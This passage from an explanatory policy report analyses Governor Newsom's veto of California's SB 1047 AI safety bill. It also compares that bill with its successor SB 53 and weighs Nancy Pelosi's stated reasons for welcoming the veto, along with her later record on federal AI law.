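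Mowshowitz conceded that this was a coherent position but thought it was wrong. He argued that a general model can do many things, and that nobody can enforce limits on its use once a developer has released its weights. His objection is strong for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because a person trying to build a biological weapon will not obey rules on how to use AI, even if a hospital may. Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" was also misleading. The bill's main duties applied to training and releasing a model, and a developer did not have to meet them again for every task the model performed.

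Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, was the only commentator Mowshowitz found who took at least part of Newsom's explanation as sincere. Ball pointed out that California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that Newsom's reasoning might lead governments to extend such paperwork across the economy.

Newsom took some action on his concern about catastrophe. On the day of the veto he signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office was already studying energy infrastructure with AI companies, and Newsom told it to examine water systems next, then communications.

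### The working group

*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) traced the working group on AI frontier models to a request Newsom made on the day of the veto. Critics objected to Li's place in the group from the start. Fortune's report of her appointment mentioned her opposition to SB 1047 and her start-up, World Labs. Mowshowitz read the choice of Li and the turn towards regulating uses of AI as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz had won Newsom over.

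The complaint has some merit, because Newsom had asked a public opponent of the bill, who had her own AI company, to help design its replacement. But a law like SB 1047 was unlikely to cover that company, World Labs. To cross the bill's $100 million threshold, it would have had to spend over 40 percent of the money it had raised on training a single model. She still had a less direct interest, since founders of AI companies may prefer light regulation in general.

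The group's conclusions were also less friendly to the industry than the critics had feared. The co-leads published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025, with contributors including Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Encode (2025), the youth group formerly called Encode Justice, summarised the report as calling for more openness about developers' safety practices, reporting of harmful incidents and strong protection for whistleblowers. *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025), a CalMatters story republished by Pasadena Now, also mentions independent audits.

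SB 1047 had contained a version of all four measures. Li could support them without contradicting herself because she had attacked the bill for its effect on open models and academic research. The report offered less on who pays when a model causes harm, which was the question that mattered most to those critics. A critique in Tech Policy Press accused it of sidestepping liability.

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The bill contains the kind of size-based rule he had criticised.

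SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same number SB 1047 used. Its full requirements apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Lower-revenue developers of such models must still publish basic information about them and report serious incidents.

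| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Financial threshold | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the fullest duties |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required of large developers |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
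| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

The Legislature had shifted SB 53's focus further toward large firms during debate. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for audits from 2030 "to address opposition concerns". In the law's findings, they acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom had cited the risk from smaller models when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but he accepted SB 53, which postponed dealing with it.

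He had also written that "adaptability is critical", but SB 53, which he later signed, is in one respect less adaptable than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its computing thresholds. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can make them.

The more charitable reading of the veto is not much better supported. SB 53 requires developers to list a model's intended uses, but their duties do not depend on whether anyone deploys the model in a hospital or a power station. Newsom continued to deal with particular uses through separate bills. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) counted more than a dozen other AI bills that he signed or vetoed that season, on subjects such as companion chatbots and automated decisions.

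Of Newsom's stated reasons for the veto, his demand for evidence is the best supported. He had asked for expert advice before legislating, and in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) he called the working group's report "a roadmap" and wrote that the law built on it. He also cited the lack of a federal framework, the condition under which he had said in 2024 that California might act alone. A California State Assembly (2025) analysis of SB 53 had also described the veto chiefly as a demand for evidence.

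Still, the differences between the two bills suggest that Newsom also objected to how much SB 1047 demanded of developers. SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. It does not forbid companies to release dangerous models, and according to Latham & Watkins it does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. Fear of that liability was the strongest part of Li's and Lofgren's case, but Newsom left it out of his veto message. SB 53 therefore addressed the concerns of Pelosi's allies better than his stated reasons for the veto had. This does not prove that they persuaded him, since technology companies also wanted lighter duties and Wiener had his own reasons to write a bill that Newsom would sign.

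## What did Pelosi say about the veto, and does her reason hold up?

Pelosi welcomed the veto on X on 29 September, the day Newsom announced it. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, she wrote that "AI springs from California" and thanked Newsom for recognising a shared responsibility to enable "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate".

She had ended her August statement on the same theme, after citing the work in Congress, her colleagues' letters and Li's warning. In the post, it was the only reason she gave. Newsom had not given that reason in his veto message.

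Lofgren also welcomed the veto that day and repeated her case for evidence and federal rules. She said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the Biden administration were "both moving on AI governance", but she did not mention small companies or universities.

Wiener, like Pelosi, presented himself as the one standing up to large companies. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He said it meant that companies building an extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

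### What a start-up would have had to do

Few start-ups or university laboratories could spend $100 million on training a model, so SB 1047 would have placed almost no duties on them directly. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill did not apply "at all" to anyone below its spending thresholds, apart from some whistleblower protections. He made one other exception, for companies that rent out very large computing clusters. They would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model. The bill set the threshold for such a cluster at 10^20 operations per second, enough in theory to perform the 10^26 operations needed to train a covered model in under 12 days.

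Public universities may have had a further exemption. The duties applied to a "person", which the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* defined with a list of private bodies ending in "any other nongovernmental organization". Unlike Stanford, which is private, the University of California could have argued that this definition did not cover it.

Suppose a start-up downloads an open model and spends $2 million on computing to fine-tune it for network security. If the original model had cost less than $100 million to train, neither company would have had any duties as a developer. If the original was a covered model, its developer would have had the duties below, but the start-up would have had none of them because it spent well under the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

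| Duty under SB 1047 | Start-up | Original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy | No | Yes, including how its tests allow for later modifications |
| Test for critical harm before release | No | Yes |
| Be able to shut the model down | No | Yes, but only copies it controls, so not the start-up's version |
| Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 | No | Yes |
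| Send the attorney general a signed statement every year | No | Yes |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No | Yes, for its own model and copies it controls |

The start-up could also have spent much more on fine-tuning before the duties applied to it. A company became a developer by fine-tuning only if it passed both the $10 million threshold and the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, roughly 15 times the start-up's $2 million. The $10 million threshold would have become the deciding one only after computing got much cheaper.

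It is less clear how responsible the original developer would have been for the start-up's version. The developer had to take reasonable care over "covered model derivatives" as well as its own model. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which suggests that the start-up's version did not count. But the definition also included any copy "combined with other software", as the start-up's security product almost certainly would be. On that reading, the original developer would have had some responsibility for a product it might never have seen.

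Suppose a criminal uses that product to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. The attorney general could have sued the original developer if it had broken one of its duties and its model had caused or materially enabled the attack. If the start-up's own software, rather than the model, had made the attack possible, the harm would not have counted against the developer. The start-up would not have been liable under SB 1047, but the bill left other laws in place, so victims could still have sued it for ordinary negligence.

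### Whether companies would have stopped releasing open models

Pelosi's reason therefore depends mostly on the indirect effect that Li and Lofgren had predicted, that large companies would stop publishing the models that start-ups and universities use.

Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made this case to Roll Call. He thought the bill would probably have shut out "players building on open source", including universities and non-profits like his own. He said open source had been "the fuel for small players getting in" over the previous 25 years of the internet. He also feared that a developer could run all the proper safety tests and still be liable after someone else modified its model.

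Surman somewhat overstated the danger. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have looked at the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how thoroughly it had investigated the risks. A company that had done all this well would have had a good defence, though not a certain one, because the bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive".

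The House Democrats raised a related objection in their letter to Newsom. They wrote that developers could not completely control how people used their products, and could hardly "certify certain outcomes" without intruding on users' privacy. The final bill would have required developers to assess, in a yearly statement to the attorney general, the harm their models might do and the risk that their safety plans would prove insufficient, but it did not require them to guarantee outcomes.

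Two other provisions give Pelosi's side more support. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have voided any contract that shifted liability under the bill to someone in exchange for access to a developer's products. This would have protected the start-up, because a large company could not have used its licence to make the start-up pay for the large company's own violations. But the large company would also have lost one way to limit its risk, and keeping its model closed was an obvious alternative.

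The bill would also have let the attorney general recover damages on top of penalties. In the power-grid example, the penalty for a first violation involving a $100 million model could not have exceeded about $10 million, but the damages might have been many times that. A company that earns little from a model it gives away could reasonably decide the risk was not worth taking. But it might already face a negligence suit under existing law, so only part of this risk would have been new.

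Even if companies had reacted this way, small developers would have lost only the largest open models. Anyone could still have published a model that cost less than $100 million to train without taking on any of the duties in the table. Losing the largest models could have mattered to a start-up competing with a company that had a much better closed model, or to researchers studying the most capable systems. But that harm is narrower than Pelosi's post implied, and it depends on a prediction about how a few companies would have behaved.

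### Whether large companies would have gained control

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the few companies subject to the bill might come to shape its rules, which fits Pelosi's reason. The bill gave some grounds for this concern, because a court would have compared a developer's safety plan with those of companies making similarly powerful models, and developers would have had to consider "industry best practices". The largest companies' practices would therefore have helped set the standard of reasonable care, and a start-up that later grew large enough to train a covered model would have had to meet it.

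Wiener's bill also contained protections against this. A state agency would have written the detailed rules, but a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The bill reserved one seat for the AI industry, one for the open-source community and two for academics with expertise in AI. Members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated. These restrictions would have made it hard for large companies to control the board from inside, but the companies could still have lobbied the politicians who appointed and could dismiss its members.

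The largest companies did not act as if they expected to benefit from the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Axios reported that, on the day of the veto, Google thanked Newsom and OpenAI said it appreciated his commitment to California's leadership in AI. Accountable Tech, a non-profit critical of the industry, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* called it "another win in California for big tech companies and AI developers".

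Large companies' opposition to the bill counts against Pelosi's reason, but a company can oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule would hurt its smaller rivals more. Meta's position is the easiest to reconcile with hers, because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models and the bill could have hurt both Meta and the start-ups that build on them. That explanation fits OpenAI less well, because it kept the models behind ChatGPT closed. If SB 1047 would have helped the largest companies dominate the industry, OpenAI would have had less reason to oppose it.

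### CalCompute

The veto also blocked CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener had written into the bill for the people Pelosi named. CalCompute would have had its own staff to train and support users. The consortium designing it would have had to report to the Legislature by January 2026 on its cost, possible funders and who could use it, and to try to place it within the University of California.

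CalCompute was still an unfunded plan when Newsom vetoed the bill, so no one lost a working computer, and SB 53 revived the plan a year later. But the price of computing is a large part of why big companies dominate AI, and CalCompute was the only part of SB 1047 that addressed it. The veto did not make training a large model cheaper. At best, it preserved small developers' access to models that large companies chose to give away, which is much less than enabling them "to dominate".

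### Pelosi's later record on AI law

After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, asked Pelosi and several of her California colleagues to lead on a federal law. MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group's president, Brad Carson, wanted them to start with the parts of SB 1047 they had supported. He chose whistleblower protection because AI companies had used non-disclosure agreements to stop staff from telling federal officials about risks.

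Carson wrote that the recipients of his letter had expressed this support in an August letter from House Democrats opposing the bill. Pelosi had not signed that letter, so in her case he was relying on a commitment her colleagues had made. But his broader request was fair, since she had opened her own August statement with the work under way in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted a similar appeal reminding members that they had cited that work "as an alternative" to California's bill.

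Federal legislation, the alternative, did not come quickly. Transformer had called it "a pipe dream" because of Republican opposition. *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025), from Rep. Doris Matsui's office, contains a letter that California Democrats sent to Senate leaders in June 2025. According to the letter, the bipartisan task force that Pelosi had praised in August 2024 recommended that Congress commission a study of existing federal and state rules. By the time of the letter, House Republicans had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Democrats wanted the Senate to remove it. The Senate did so by 99 votes to 1.

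When supporters of the ban tried to revive it that autumn, Pelosi sided with the states. On 26 November 2025, she and about 80 other House Democrats signed a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). They opposed adding the ban to the annual defence bill. They also opposed an executive order that President Trump was reportedly preparing, which would have challenged state AI laws in court and withheld federal money from states that kept them. Khanna and Bera, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, also signed. Lofgren's name is not on the letter.

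The signatories praised SB 53 as "a common-sense framework" that protected the public without "overburdening smaller developers". They called the states "laboratories of democracy" and wrote that the federal government had yet to "even seriously discuss" a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability. Pelosi had given a very different account in August 2024, when she presented Congress as hard at work on the subject. Her signature on a group letter is weaker evidence of her views than a statement of her own, but it puts her on record in favour of SB 53 and against overriding state laws while there was no federal replacement.

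Her positions on the two bills are compatible if she opposed SB 1047 because it might harm open models. SB 53 is much less likely to harm them, because it does not make developers liable for other people's misuse. But if she was concerned about the direct burden on small developers, her different positions are hard to defend, because SB 1047 had spared them too. The change of president also matters, because by late 2025 a Republican administration was trying to stop states from setting their own AI rules.

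In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that combined both ideas. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It is unclear from the letter Pelosi had signed whether she would support the draft, because the signatories objected to blocking state laws without "any meaningful federal alternative", and this draft offered one.

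Pressure for a federal law grew that September. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced a bipartisan appeal in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that this might not happen quickly. Wiener, who will take Pelosi's seat when she leaves the House in January 2027, has called for "very strong action" on AI in the new Congress, according to Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*.
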